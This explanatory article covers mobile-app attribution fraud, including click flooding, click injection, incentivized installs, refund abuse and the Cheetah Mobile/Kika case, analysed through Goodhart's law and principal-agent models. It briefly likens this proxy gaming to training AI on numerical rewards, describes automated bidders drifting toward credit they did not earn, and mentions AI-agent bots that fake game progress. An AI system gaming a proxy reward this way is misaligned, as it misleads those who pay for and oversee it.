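# Attribution fraud in mobile advertising and what it teaches about rewarding measurable proxies

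## How app installs are counted, credited and paid for

Attribution fraud in mobile advertising means collecting money for app installs that one's own advertising did not cause. App companies often pay an ad network a fixed sum each time a tracking system credits one of the network's ads with an install. The industry calls this crediting *attribution*. It relies on records of clicks and app openings, and for more than a decade networks, app developers and criminals have made money by tampering with those records. Some take credit for installs that would have happened anyway, and others report installs that never happened. Anyone who rewards a measurable stand-in for what they want (a *proxy*) faces some version of this problem, including engineers who train AI systems on numerical rewards.

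### From the click to the first opening

When someone playing a free game taps a banner for a taxi app, the tap opens a tracking link that belongs to a *measurement partner*, a company the advertiser hires to record clicks and installs and to assign credit for the installs. According to *Mobile attribution*, a guide from AppsFlyer, one of the largest of these companies, the partner's server logs the time, the campaign and, where possible, an identifier for the phone, then sends the user to the app store. At this point the partner has a record of the click but doesn't know whether the user will install the app.

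On Android, according to Google's developer documentation, the Play store keeps its own record of the link that brought the user, the time of the click and the time the installation began, and lets the new app read it for 90 days. The store counts the download when it finishes, but at that point the measurement partner has not received any report of it.

The partner first learns of an install when the user opens the app, because it relies on a small piece of code that the developer has built into the app, which cannot run until then. The code reports the phone's identifier and the time of opening, and the partner looks for an earlier click from the same phone. An "install" in advertising therefore means a first opening. Google's *How app key events are attributed* gives the same reason for logging installs as "first opens" in Google's analytics product.

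A person who downloads an app and never opens it counts as an install in the app store's figures but not in the tracking tool's, as Segment, a customer-data company, warns its clients. AppsFlyer dates an install to the first launch, app stores to the download, and ad networks to the moment the user engaged with the ad. Of the people who launch an app after engaging with an ad, AppsFlyer finds that almost 62% do so within 15 minutes, 72% within an hour and a little over 97% within seven days. Credit is not settled until the app is opened, so a click that reaches the tracking tool after the download has begun can still count.

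Two rules determine which ad gets credit for an install. Under the *last-click rule*, all the credit goes to the last recorded ad click before the install. The *attribution window* sets how long after a click an install can still be credited to it. At AppsFlyer, the window is seven days by default and can be set from one to 30 days. If there was no click, an ad the user only saw in the previous 24 hours or so may get the credit instead. If nothing qualifies, the install is *organic*, which means only that the tracking system credits it to no ad.

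Some of the largest ad sellers do not share their click data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining mobile measurement partner*, lists Meta, Google Ads, TikTok, Snap, X and Apple Search Ads among these *self-reporting networks*. When a new install appears, the partner sends each network the phone's advertising identifier, and each replies with any engagement it has on record. More than one network may claim the same install, so the partner orders the claims by time, credits one network, and sends it a confirming message called a *postback*.

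iPhones complicate this, because apps there need the user's permission to share the identifier, and Adjust's *Mobile app trends* (2026), from another measurement partner, puts the average consent rate at 38%. Apple therefore runs a parallel system that identifies no individual user. In Apple's *AdAttributionKit* the device itself sends the postbacks, with Apple's cryptographic signature on them. One network learns that it won, and up to five others learn that they qualified and lost. Even here, nothing counts until the user launches the app.

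### Who earns what

The *advertiser* is the company that makes the app. A large advertiser often hires an *agency* to divide its budget among *ad networks*. The networks buy ad space in other companies' apps and websites, and may pass some of the work to smaller traffic sellers, called *sub-publishers*. According to Rosenfelder's *The marketer's field guide to mobile ad fraud* (AppsFlyer, about 2020), the advertiser's data often identifies a sub-publisher only by a generic ID.

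Uber's advertising in the mid-2010s shows how long the chain of intermediaries can get. Uber hired the agency Fetch, which hired many ad networks. AdExchanger reports that Phunware was one of them. Uber later sued some of the networks, along with roughly 100 defendants it could not name, whom AdExchanger presumed to be sub-publishers.

Most of these parties earn more when installs increase. Networks and publishers typically collect a price per install, a higher price for a later action such as finishing a tutorial, or a fee or percentage on each sale. According to AdExchanger's (2017) summary of press coverage of the first lawsuit, Uber's contract with Fetch required payment only for ads that led to installs. Agencies can also receive volume rebates from networks. Uber alleged, according to Parker in Campaign Asia, that Fetch kept rebates it should have passed on. Fetch denied any wrongdoing.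 Self-reporting networks are the exception because they usually charge per click. AppsFlyer's *Lookback window* says that they charge for any click inside the window, even if it was not the last.

The measurement partner is meant to be neutral, but its fees can also rise with the number of installs it counts. *Mobile Attribution Pricing, Plans, and Terms*, published by AppsFlyer's competitor Airbridge, gives AppsFlyer's list price as $0.07 per conversion. Airbridge itself bills by monthly users or by attributed installs. Rijo counts seven firms that Meta has certified for this work, and one of them, Adjust, belongs to AppLovin, which sells app advertising. None of this proves bias, and measurement partners have a commercial reason to avoid it because their business depends on advertisers' trust.

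A bigger weakness is that the sellers of the advertising also supply the main evidence of whether it worked. Unity runs an ad network, and its documentation *What is attribution* states that correct credit requires ad sources to report their engagements accurately.

### What an install costs

Adjust publishes global benchmarks from the apps it tracks. Its figures for 2025 look like this:

| App type | Price per install | Paid installs per organic install | Users still active on day 30 |
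|---|---|---|---|
| Games | $0.56 | 3.33 | 5% |
| E-commerce | $0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Finance | $1.13 | 1.13 | 2% |

Prices vary widely around these averages. Installs of slot-machine games cost $4.47 each. *UK and Ireland app install costs gain 80% to $3.85* (Rijo, 2026) reports newer Adjust figures for e-commerce apps, covering the first half of 2026. The global median was $1.08 per install, with India at $0.10, the United States at $3.28, and Britain and Ireland at $3.85. A click cost about $0.10. Paid installs had risen to 0.72 for each organic one.

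The paid-to-organic ratio deserves some suspicion, partly because it depends heavily on which apps are sampled. Adjust's ratio for games implies that 77% of installs are paid, while Linkrunner's *Mobile App Growth Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 92 apps of various kinds, found that the median app got 82.6% of its installs organically. The ratio also depends on the attribution system. Each time a network takes credit for an organic install, that install is counted as paid, and the app appears to depend on advertising a little more than it does.

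The last column of the table matters more to the advertiser than the first. Dividing price by retention gives roughly $11 for a game player who is still using the app after a month, $33 for a shopper and $57 for a user of a finance app. These figures are crude because the retention rates include organic users, and rounding alone could move the finance figure by $10 or more. The advertiser would rather pay for users who stay, but it pays for installs.

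### Credit and cause

An app advertiser pays for something easier to count than what it wants, and several steps removed from it. The maker of a taxi app wants customers who will still order rides next year. It cannot wait a year to pay its suppliers, so it pays for installs, expecting a fairly steady fraction of installers to stay. It cannot see which ads produced the installs, so it pays for credited installs, assuming that the last ad a person clicked had something to do with the install. It usually cannot see the clicks either, so it accepts someone else's report of them.

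Ad networks can get credit for installs they didn't cause. In an invented example, 100 people in a town install the taxi app in one week, and the app maker pays $2 per credited install. Eighty of them had already decided to install it, because a friend recommended it or because it was raining. The other 20 had never heard of it until network A showed them a video, which they clicked. Network B buys the ad slot above the search results. Fifty of the 80 search for the app by name, tap B's ad because it is at the top, and install the app.

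Under the last-click rule, A earns $40 for 20 installs and B earns $100 for 50. The remaining 30 installs are organic. The week would have ended with 80 installs without A, but still with 100 without B. The app maker has therefore paid $140 for 20 extra users, or $7 each, while its dashboard shows a price of $2 per install.

The dashboard also makes B look like the better partner. B delivers more volume at the same price, and its users will probably stay longer because they already wanted the app. Checking the quality of the users therefore doesn't expose the problem, but withholding B's ads from a random part of the town would. AppsFlyer's help pages define attribution as determining what "motivated (caused)" the install, but the procedure looks up the most recent qualifying engagement, which may not have caused it.

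### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". People now usually put this more loosely, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. That version is hard to apply because it leaves out how the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms. In their model, someone has a true goal *G* but can act only on a proxy *M*, for instance by keeping every option whose *M* is above some threshold.

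The mildest is *regressional*. Here *M* equals *G* plus random noise, so choosing high values of *M* also chooses lucky noise. An advertiser tries 200 sub-publishers for a week and keeps the ten whose users spent the most. Those ten are probably better than average, and they were probably luckier than average too, and the luck will not carry over. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, with the noise averaging zero, a sub-publisher that scores *m* above the average should really be better by only

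*m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, that is half. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much to discount. I think both views could be right, because discounting corrects the forecast, but the advertiser still ends up with some mediocre sub-publishers that happened to have a good week.

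*Extremal* failures come from pushing the proxy beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Across ordinary placements, a higher click rate may well go with more interest in the app. But an advertiser that searches the whole market for the highest click rates will find games with close buttons so small that people hit the ad by mistake. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate, because behavior changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

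In the *causal* variant, the advertiser's own intervention breaks the link. Suppose people who click an ad three times before installing turn out to be good customers, because eagerness makes them both click and stay. If the advertiser then shows everyone the ad until they have clicked three times, it gets more clicks without making people more eager.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, which they say may be legend, about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. In their model of this "cobra effect", a payment gives the agent a reason to raise the metric, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that the payer overlooked or assumed was constant. Advertising fits the model closely. Before anyone paid for credited installs, a click report meant that somebody had clicked. Once the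 payments began, networks noticed that a server can send click reports without anyone clicking.

The harm from rewarding a proxy depends on the size of its largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. If extreme errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own), then among the top-scoring options a higher score tends to go with a lower value of the goal. An advertiser that ranks networks by installs may be in the second case, because a network can bring in only as many real users as it can reach, while a script can report any number of fake installs.

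### Stolen credit and invented installs

*Credit theft* means claiming a real install that the claimant did not cause, typically by reporting a click that nobody made. *Fabrication* means reporting installs or later actions that no genuine user made. Rosenfelder makes the same distinction, using the terms "attribution hijacking" and "fake installs", and sorts cases by whether the user and the engagement with the ad are real. Device farms are rooms full of phones on which workers or scripts click real ads and download real apps. They do not fit this scheme well, because the clicks are real but no genuine user makes them. They still count as fabrication because the advertiser gains no customers from the installs.

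After credit theft, the advertiser still has a user, but it has either paid for someone it would have got for free or paid the wrong network, while the network that brought in the user goes unpaid. After fabrication, the advertiser has paid and has no user. Credit theft is technically easy but limited by the number of real installs. Fabrication takes more skill, because fraudsters have to simulate plausible users in bulk, but it has no natural limit.

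Rosenfelder distinguishes fraud, which is deliberate, from invalid traffic, which falls outside the campaign's rules but may be accidental, such as ads shown in the wrong country. In the taxi example, Network B collected $100 for installs it did not cause, but it fits neither description because it broke no rule and forged no click.

This can happen without anyone at B planning it. Networks commonly leave the buying to an *automated bidder*, a system that learns from postbacks and moves spending towards whatever produces the most credited installs. People who are about to install an app anyway are the cheapest source of credit, so the bidder gradually shifts spending towards them. A filter for forged clicks would catch a cheat who used them to claim credit for these installs, but it would find nothing wrong at B. B's staff may sincerely believe that their ads work, and an outside company's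 figures support them.

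## Choosing which event to pay for

An app maker that distrusts installs can instead pay for *impressions* (each time an ad appears on a screen), clicks, registrations, purchases or users who are still active after a month. Later events are closer to what the app maker wants, but they are rarer and take longer to happen.

Later events also cost more. In Adjust's figures for shopping apps in the first half of 2026, as Rijo reports them, a thousand impressions cost $3.19, a click cost $0.10 and an install cost $1.08. Only 13% of new users came back the next day, so each user who did cost about $8. A cheap early event doesn't guarantee a cheap later one. Among apps for finding deals, the price of a click fell from $0.17 in 2024 to $0.06, while the price of an install rose 30% to $2.69. An advertiser that judged its agency on click prices would have seen an improvement even as installs became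 more expensive.

| Paid event | What it shows | What a fake takes | Delay | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | An ad was on a screen | A false message | None | 0.2% |
| Click | Possible interest | A false message | None | 1% |
| Install | Someone opened the app once | A forged report, or a few cents to a real person | Minutes to days | 3% |
| Registration | Someone gave their details | A phone number, if the app checks one | Often the same day | 5% |
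| Purchase | Someone paid once | The purchase price, unless it comes back | Days or weeks | 60% |
| Active on day 30 | Someone kept using the app | A phone or person kept busy for a month | A month | 19% |

The last column roughly estimates how much the count bought with $1,000 varies by chance (one divided by the square root of the count). It assumes that half of installers register, three in 1,000 buy something and 3% are active on day 30. An advertiser can count impressions almost perfectly but learns little about its customers from them. Purchases are more informative, but their count varies much more by chance. A network that brought three buyers last week could bring one or six next week without having changed anything.

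Advertisers still have a good reason to prefer late events. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024), a theoretical study of ad auctions, proves that an advertiser that bids and pays per action should bid what the action is worth to it, whatever its rivals do. The advertiser doesn't have to forecast how many people will click or buy, which helps newcomers with no past data. The proof applies when the platform can track every action accurately, which app advertisers often can't count on.

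### Paying for one part of the job

An ad network can work at finding many installers and at finding people who will like the app, but a payment per install rewards only the number of installers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one example, a teacher paid by test scores may stop teaching creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the test covers.

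In their model a worker divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured one (2). The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate *α* for each unit of measured output. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a higher *α* draws effort out of task 2, and the best rate is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task makes the other harder. The worker's dislike of risk is *r*, and *σ*² is the noise in the measurement.

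The fraction *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much of task 2 the worker gives up for each extra unit of task 1. Suppose effort on volume and effort on quality are each worth $1 a unit, and a network drops 0.6 units of quality for every unit of volume it adds. Ignoring risk, the advertiser should pay $0.40 per unit of volume, because each unit adds $1 of value but loses $0.60 in quality. Counting installs more accurately would not raise this figure, because the loss is in quality, which nobody counts.

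In an extreme case the best rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a builder whose punctuality the homeowner can measure but whose care she can't. If careless work makes the whole job worthless, and time spent on punctuality is taken from care, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to neglect care entirely, so she does better paying a flat fee. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of decent work without extra pay. That may be true of builders, but it isn't true of an automated bidder, and an ad network on a flat fee could simply buy fewer ads.

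A footnote in the paper covers a case closer to fraud, in which the worker can manipulate the measure and wastes resources by doing so. The best pay rate then balances that waste against the real work the pay encourages. For an advertiser, this means paying less for an event that is easy to fake, even if it would be a good sign of a customer when genuine.

### Installs from people who want the money

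One cheap way to deliver installs is to pay users to install the app. Google (2017) calls an install *incentivized* if the user is offered money, goods or the equivalent for it. A developer pays a platform, the platform lists the offer inside money-earning apps, and a measurement partner often certifies that the user has done the task. These users are real and do open the app, but they install it for the reward rather than out of the interest that an install is supposed to indicate.

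For *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*, Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) published a simple voice memo app and bought 500 incentivized installs from each of three platforms, at different times. They received 1,679 installs in total, and Google's statistics showed no others during the campaigns. Two of the platforms each delivered all of its installs within two hours.

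Few of the new users cared about voice memos. Recording was the only thing the app could do, but only 44% of users from the two faster platforms pressed the record button, and 6% of those from the third, RankApp. A day later, seven people in total pressed it. Nearly half of RankApp's installs sent no data to the researchers' server, probably because nobody opened the app. Most of the other users seem to have been installing apps for money, as a living or a sideline. Depending on the platform, 42% to 98% of users had at least one other app with a word like "money", "reward" or "cash" in its name. The public install count on Google Play still rose from zero to over 1,000.

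The researchers also watched the market from the buyers' side. For three months in 2019 they collected offers from eight money-earning apps, and found 2,126 offers for 922 advertised apps. The average reward depended on the task:

| Task | Share of offers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install and open | 47% | $0.06 |
| Register | 11% | $0.34 |
| Use the app, for example by reaching a level | 37% | $0.50 |
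| Make a purchase | 5% | $2.98 |

An ordinary advertised install cost about $1.22 at the time, roughly 20 times the reward for an incentivized one, so a middleman could promise ordinary installs and deliver incentivized ones. This may well have happened to some advertisers. Farooqi and colleagues wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps they had seen in the offers, and the three who replied all said they knew nothing about the offers. One had hired several marketing firms to find users who were not paid to install the app.

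The effect on public install counts looks strong. Over a typical campaign, the count rose for 12% of apps on platforms that vet their clients and 16% on platforms that don't, compared with 2% of a comparison group of 300 apps. The researchers were surprised that the cheaper platforms, which don't vet clients, did better. One likely reason is that Google shows install counts only in steps. The typical app on these platforms had 100 or 1,000 installs, so a small purchase could lift it to the next step, while most apps on the vetting platforms started from around half a million or more.

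During the campaign, 7.5% of apps on vetted platforms entered Google's top charts, compared with 3.1% of the comparison group. On unvetted platforms, 2.5% did, which is no better than chance. Google ranks apps partly by how much people use them, and the vetted platforms mostly sold tasks such as registering or playing to a certain level. The results are consistent with buyers getting whichever measure they paid for, but they don't prove it. A company that can afford a vetted platform is probably advertising elsewhere too, and the study couldn't separate the effects.

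Google did little to stop any of this at the time. Install counts later fell for only 2% of the apps on unvetted platforms and for none on the vetted ones. Google's current policy, *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs*, forbids inflating install counts and bans apps whose main function is to pay people to install other apps.

The business has grown anyway, largely by paying for later events. PPC Land (2026) cites an AppsFlyer ranking in which over a third of the leading sources of new users reward those users in some way. One of these services, Freecash, reached second place in the US App Store in early 2026. Malwarebytes' *Get paid to scroll TikTok?* (2026) reports that its rewards run from one cent for a few minutes of daily play to over $100 for reaching a high level within a time limit. Apple removed the app in April, but PocketGamer.biz's *Almedia’s Freecash returns to Apple App Store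 following removal* (2026) reports that it is back in both major app stores.

### Whether deeper events keep fraud out

Advertisers troubled by fake installs are often told to pay for a later event, because a bot can fake an install more easily than a month of play or a bank deposit. AppsFlyer's 2026 figures partly support this advice. On iPhones, a common trick is to forge the receipt that the app store issues for a genuine download. AppsFlyer finds that forged receipts make up 99.0% of the fraud it detects in news apps and 98.2% in social media, where a download or a basic sign-up is enough to earn the money. The share falls to 54.3% in finance and 39.3% in gambling, where advertisers tend to pay only after the user has done something valuable, so a forged receipt alone isn't enough.

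But gambling also has the highest fraud rate. On Android, AppsFlyer judged 59% of gambling installs fraudulent in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31% in finance, 10% in shopping and 7% in games. The iPhone figures cover the kinds of fraud AppsFlyer caught, while the Android figures cover the amount, so they can't show what would happen if a single app changed the event it pays for. They show that demanding harder actions has not kept fraudsters away from gambling. AppsFlyer blames high payouts, the market's fast growth and heavy spending at the end of the year. High payouts make it worthwhile for fraudsters to build fakes much more elaborate than a receipt.

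The usual advice is to pay for actions after the install, as game companies have long done. AdExchanger's *Game Apps Are Cutting Down On Install Fraud*, which covers AppsFlyer research from 2020, reports that install fraud was 3.8% in games and 32% in other apps. But fraud in later events, such as registrations and completed levels, was twice as common in games as elsewhere. Michel Hayet of AppsFlyer attributed this to the industry's habit of paying for those events. Some of the fraud had probably moved from installs to later events, which the install figures don't cover.

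Hayet also pointed out that when fakes of a later event succeed, the network behind them looks like a source of especially good users. An advertiser that isn't fooled by a network with many installs and no purchases may send more money to one with forged purchases.

### Buying, collecting and asking for a refund

Users can exploit rewards for purchases by getting refunds, even though a purchase seems the safest event to reward because it requires real money. adjoe, which sells rewarded advertising, describes the scheme in *New Fraud Threat in Rewarded UA*. A user buys something in a game with a real credit card and immediately collects a reward, which can be $50 or more. The user then asks Apple or Google for a refund, often claiming that the charge was unauthorized. By the time the store returns the money, the advertiser's records show a paying customer, and the reward is gone.

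Refunds can wipe out the return from one network while barely changing the advertiser's overall return. In adjoe's invented example, network A brings 1,000 users at $1 each, and three of them make a $50 purchase, so the advertiser earns back 15% of what it spent there. Network B brings 20,000 users at the same price and earns back 6.25%. If A's three buyers all get refunds, A's return falls to zero, but the overall return only falls from 6.67% to 5.95%, which looks like normal weekly variation. An advertiser that doesn't trace refunds to the network that supplied the user will keep treating A as its best partner.

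Measurement partners can trace refunds if the developer sets up purchase checks, which adjoe recommends. Tracing refunds corrects the advertiser's figures but doesn't by itself recover a reward the user has already cashed out. Some services therefore delay the reward. JustDice's *What is Purchase Cashback?* describes a program that gives users back half of each purchase, up to $50 per game, and keeps the reward pending until the store confirms the purchase, usually within 48 hours. A refund claimed on the fourth day would usually come after that hold had ended.

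### What a fake is worth

Whether an event is safe to pay for depends on whether faking it costs more than the payout. Suppose a game maker pays $2 per install. If half of genuine installers register, an honest network needs $4 per registration to earn the same amount. If one in ten makes a $10 purchase, the network needs $20 per purchase. Payouts therefore rise as the event gets rarer, and fraudsters who fake the event collect the higher payout too.

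If a fake costs *c* and the payout is *P*, faking loses money on average only when the advertiser catches more than a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of the fakes before paying. Suppose forging an install costs one cent. To register a player, the game sends a code to a phone number, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of passing such a check at $0.26 in the United States.

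| Paid event | Payout | Cost of a fake | Fakes the advertiser must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | $2 | $0.01 | 99.5% |
| Registration | $4 | $0.27 | 93% |
| $10 purchase | $20 | $10.27 | 49% |
| $10 purchase, later refunded | $20 | $0.27 | 99% |

Paying for a later event helps as long as the cost of a fake grows faster than the payout. Refunds cancel nearly all of the added cost of faking a purchase. They leave a fraudster with $19.73 for each fake purchase that gets through, compared with $1.99 for a forged install, so a handful is worth the trouble and too few to stand out. In Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, passing the phone check costs $4.93 on average, so a fake registration would lose money at a $4 payout even if the advertiser made no other checks.

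The costs in the third column can also fall. An ad-buying company interviewed in AppsFlyer's report describes bots that AI agents run on the phone. These bots finish advanced game levels and make small purchases.

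## Deciding which ad gets the credit

Whatever event an advertiser pays for, it also has to decide which network to pay. Under the last-click rule, credit goes to the network that reported the last click before an install is recorded, even if the user never saw an ad or had already decided to install the app. Networks exploit this rule either by reporting clicks from so many phones that some happen to come before an install, or by reporting a click once they know an install has begun.

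### Click flooding

In *click flooding*, a network reports clicks from a huge number of phones whose owners have clicked nothing. Most of these reports earn nothing, but some of the owners happen to install the advertised app within the attribution window. If no later click is recorded, the network gets the credit.

Suppose a network reports one false click from each of 10 million phones, and 0.1% of the owners, or 10,000 people, would have installed the app in the next seven days anyway. Other networks get the credit for a fifth of these installs because they report later clicks, which leaves 8,000. At $2 each, the fraudulent network collects $16,000, and the advertiser gains no additional users. Only one false click in 1,250 earns money, but sending one costs almost nothing, and the network can use the same phones to claim installs of other apps.

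Most of this money comes from installs that would otherwise count as organic. People who install an app after really clicking an ad mostly open it within 15 minutes, and a false click has to land in that gap to take credit from the network behind the real click. If the flooder sends each phone one click a day at a random time, the chance of hitting a particular 15-minute gap is about 1%. When a user installs the app without clicking an ad, there is no competing click, so a false click anywhere in the attribution window gets the credit. A flooder therefore earns more from apps that more people install on their own. Floods leave statistical traces because the timing of the false clicks is unrelated to the time of the install.

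### Click injection

*Click injection* needs far fewer clicks. Android announces new installs to other apps on the phone so that apps can work together. An app already on the phone can detect that the user is installing a taxi app and report a fake click on an ad for it before the user opens the taxi app. Adjust's *Click Injection filtering* describes the resulting last click as "impossible to beat". Adjust says this fraud affects only Android because it depends on those announcements.

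Peter Hamilton, chief executive of the measurement company Tune, told AdExchanger in *Google Shares Play Store Data To Stamp Out Mobile Click Injection Fraud*, "In that instant, you only need one click to get credit." An injected click takes credit from a genuine ad click as easily as it claims an organic install. Tune estimated that click injection causes losses of at least $700 million a year, about a third of all install fraud. Singular, another measurement company, found that injection made up at least 35% of the fraud it blocked each month. Both companies sell fraud protection, but their estimates of injection's share are close.

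Some advertisers may not have minded much. Oliver Mills, who ran mobile marketing at Hotels.com, told AdExchanger that many of the networks' clients must be happy "to keep spending blindly", because otherwise the networks would have had to change.

### Cheetah Mobile and Kika

The best-known case became public on November 26, 2018, when BuzzFeed News published findings from the measurement company Kochava about eight Android apps with more than two billion combined downloads. Seven belonged to Cheetah Mobile, a Chinese company listed in New York, and included Clean Master, Battery Doctor and CM File Manager. The eighth was Kika Keyboard, from Kika Tech, a company Cheetah had invested in. According to Kochava, the apps were claiming payments, typically $0.50 to $3, for installs they had not caused.

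Kochava tested the apps and recorded on video what they did when a user installed another app. The Cheetah apps had permission to see new downloads and to open other apps. When they detected a download, they checked whether anyone was paying for installs of that app and, if so, sent clicks to claim the payment. They were also programmed to open the new app without the user's knowledge, because the payment depends on the first opening.

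Kika Keyboard could act even earlier, because a keyboard app can read what the user types. When someone searched the Play store, it looked for offers to pay for installs of related apps and sent clicks for those apps before the user had chosen one. Grant Simmons of Kochava compared this to placing bets on many apps at once. This method needs far fewer clicks than ordinary click flooding, because people searching for an app are much more likely to install one.

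Kika Keyboard and one of the Cheetah apps spread their claims over more than 20 ad networks, sometimes under false app names, so that nobody would notice how many installs they were getting credit for. Praneet Sharma of the ad fraud investigation firm Method Media Intelligence did a separate analysis for BuzzFeed News and agreed with Kochava that Kika's own software was sending the clicks.

Kika's US manager first thanked BuzzFeed News for raising the matter, and its chief executive promised to fix any such code, but on November 29 Kika Tech (2018) called the allegations false. Cheetah blamed *SDKs*, the ready-made code that ad companies supply for app makers to build into their apps. Kochava replied that the SDK in question was Cheetah's own, which Cheetah denied. On November 27, Cheetah Mobile (2018) promised to stop working with any SDK supplier that turned out to be cheating. Cheetah's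 share price fell by a third, which according to Yicai Global cut its market value by nearly $400 million.

Cheetah then threatened to sue Kochava and published a detailed rebuttal, most of which appears in Adgully's *Cheetah Mobile slams Kochava’s claims of its apps engaging in ad fraud*. Cheetah argued that Kochava had run its tests on a simulated phone where unrelated ad software was also running, and that the false clicks appeared even after all of Cheetah's apps had been uninstalled. It said that nearly 97% of its overseas revenue from utility apps came through other companies' SDKs, and that it owned less than 5% of Kika and had no say in running it. It also said it had removed two suppliers' SDKs from its apps as a precaution.

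If the clicks appeared on the simulated phone with or without Cheetah's apps, the videos proved nothing about Cheetah. Readers could not settle this from the two companies' statements, but Google could investigate. After more than a week, it removed CM File Manager and Kika Keyboard from the Play store on December 3. BuzzFeed News reported in *Google Removed Two Popular Cheetah Mobile And Kika Tech Apps* that Google had found code for stealing credit in the two apps themselves, which contradicted Cheetah's explanation. Cheetah did not dispute the finding. It told investors that File Manager had earned less than $58,000 in the previous quarter, or 0.03% of the company's revenue.

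Google's investigation also gave some support to the idea that outside SDKs were stealing credit. Kleidermacher (2018), in *Tackling ads abuse in apps and SDKs*, reported that Google had found the same abuse in three ad networks' SDKs. Google believed most of the affected developers had not known about the abuse, so it gave them a short time to remove the SDKs. It published findings against two of the eight apps Kochava had identified, and on December 7 it was still reviewing others.

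### Why elapsed time is ambiguous

An injected click often arrives less than a minute before the user opens the app, but rejecting every click with a very short *click-to-install time* works badly, for the reason the table shows. The times in the first row come from Singular's example, and the other three rows are invented.

| What happened | Click | User presses Install | First opening | Click-to-install time |
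|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real click | 10:15:01 | 10:15:05 | 10:15:37 | 36 seconds |
| Real click, small app | 10:15:01 | 10:15:05 | 10:15:20 | 19 seconds |
| Injected click | 10:15:08 | 10:15:05 | 10:15:37 | 29 seconds |
| Injected click, user opens the app after lunch | 10:15:08 | 10:15:05 | 13:40:00 | 3 hours 25 minutes |

A 20-second limit rejects one of the real clicks and accepts both injected ones. A 30-second limit catches the injected click in the third row but still rejects the real click in the second. To catch the injected click in the last row, the advertiser would need a limit of several hours, which would also reject most genuine installs. The click-to-install time depends on the size of the app, the speed of the connection and how soon the user opens the app, and the advertiser knows little about any of them.

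Comparing the second and third columns separates the four cases without any limit, because the real clicks come before the user presses Install and the injected ones come after.

### The Install Referrer

Measurement partners could not easily make that comparison at first, because they had no reliable record of when an installation began. Google addressed this in November 2017 by announcing the Install Referrer, an interface that lets a newly installed app retrieve the start time of its own installation from the Play store (Marin, 2017, *Google Play Referrer API*).

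Airbridge's *Injection Prevention* assumes the user decides to install when they press the Install button, so a later click cannot have influenced the decision. Suppose network A gets the real click at 10:15:01, the user presses Install, and network B injects a click at 10:15:08. The last-click rule would credit B. If the measurement partner knows when the install started, it rejects B's click and credits A. If there was no real click, Adjust counts the install as organic.

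This check relies on the order of two events, so nobody has to guess how quickly honest users act. It also uses a record from the store, which the network claiming the money doesn't control. Google sells app advertising too, so it isn't wholly disinterested, but it is a more reliable source than B.

The interface closed another loophole. The store used to send the new app an internal Android message identifying the link that had brought the user, and Singular found that fraudsters were sending fake ones. This worked well because measurement partners trusted such messages more than other evidence. Now the app requests this information directly from the store. Google's documentation also lists two versions of each timestamp, one from the phone and one from Google's servers, which should help when the phone's clock is wrong.

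A false click can still get credit after it has been caught. Airbridge lets advertisers label the install as suspicious, label it and withhold the postback from the network, or refuse the credit altogether. It advises them to start with labels, because the stricter settings can affect how the ads perform. An advertiser that only labels installs will see the fraud in its reports, but the network will still get the credit and the postback. Adjust's strict mode rejects everything from a source once it has caught a single false click.

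Airbridge also makes an exception for clicks that come more than 30 days after the installation. Someone who downloaded an app and forgot about it may open it because of a new ad.

The install-start time can't catch a false click that arrives before the user presses Install. Airbridge counts such clicks as valid, so a flood of false clicks passes the check. The clicks that Kika Keyboard sent while people were still searching would pass too. An advertiser could stop both by requiring each click to match the link in the store's record, since nobody followed those clicks into the store. But this stricter rule would also deny credit to ads that people saw and remembered without clicking.

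The check is weaker outside Google Play. Huawei's app store also supplies an install-start time, but for other sources Adjust has only the time when the installation finished, so it misses clicks injected during the download. Airbridge's filter doesn't work outside Google Play.

The advertiser's measurement partner also has to use the information. A year after the launch, Kleidermacher was still urging the industry to "insist on this standard of proof." The clicks that Kochava attributed to Cheetah's apps came after the download had begun, and the interface exposes that timing. If these clicks still earned money in late 2018, many advertisers were probably not checking for them.

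### Honest clicks, reported late

The last-click rule can credit the wrong ad even if every click is real. *Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that report genuine clicks but choose when to report them. When the user's browser passed through the measurement partner's server on its way to the store, the partner could record the time of the click itself. The paper argues that the industry has since moved towards sending the user straight to the store while the network reports the click separately, so the advertiser has to trust the network's timing.

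Suppose a user clicks network A's ad at 10:40 and network B's at 10:50, and installs the app at 11:00. B deserves the credit under the last-click rule. But if A waits 15 minutes before reporting its click, the click appears to have happened at 10:55, and A gets the credit. Waiting is risky because A doesn't know when the user will install, and a report that arrives after the install earns nothing.

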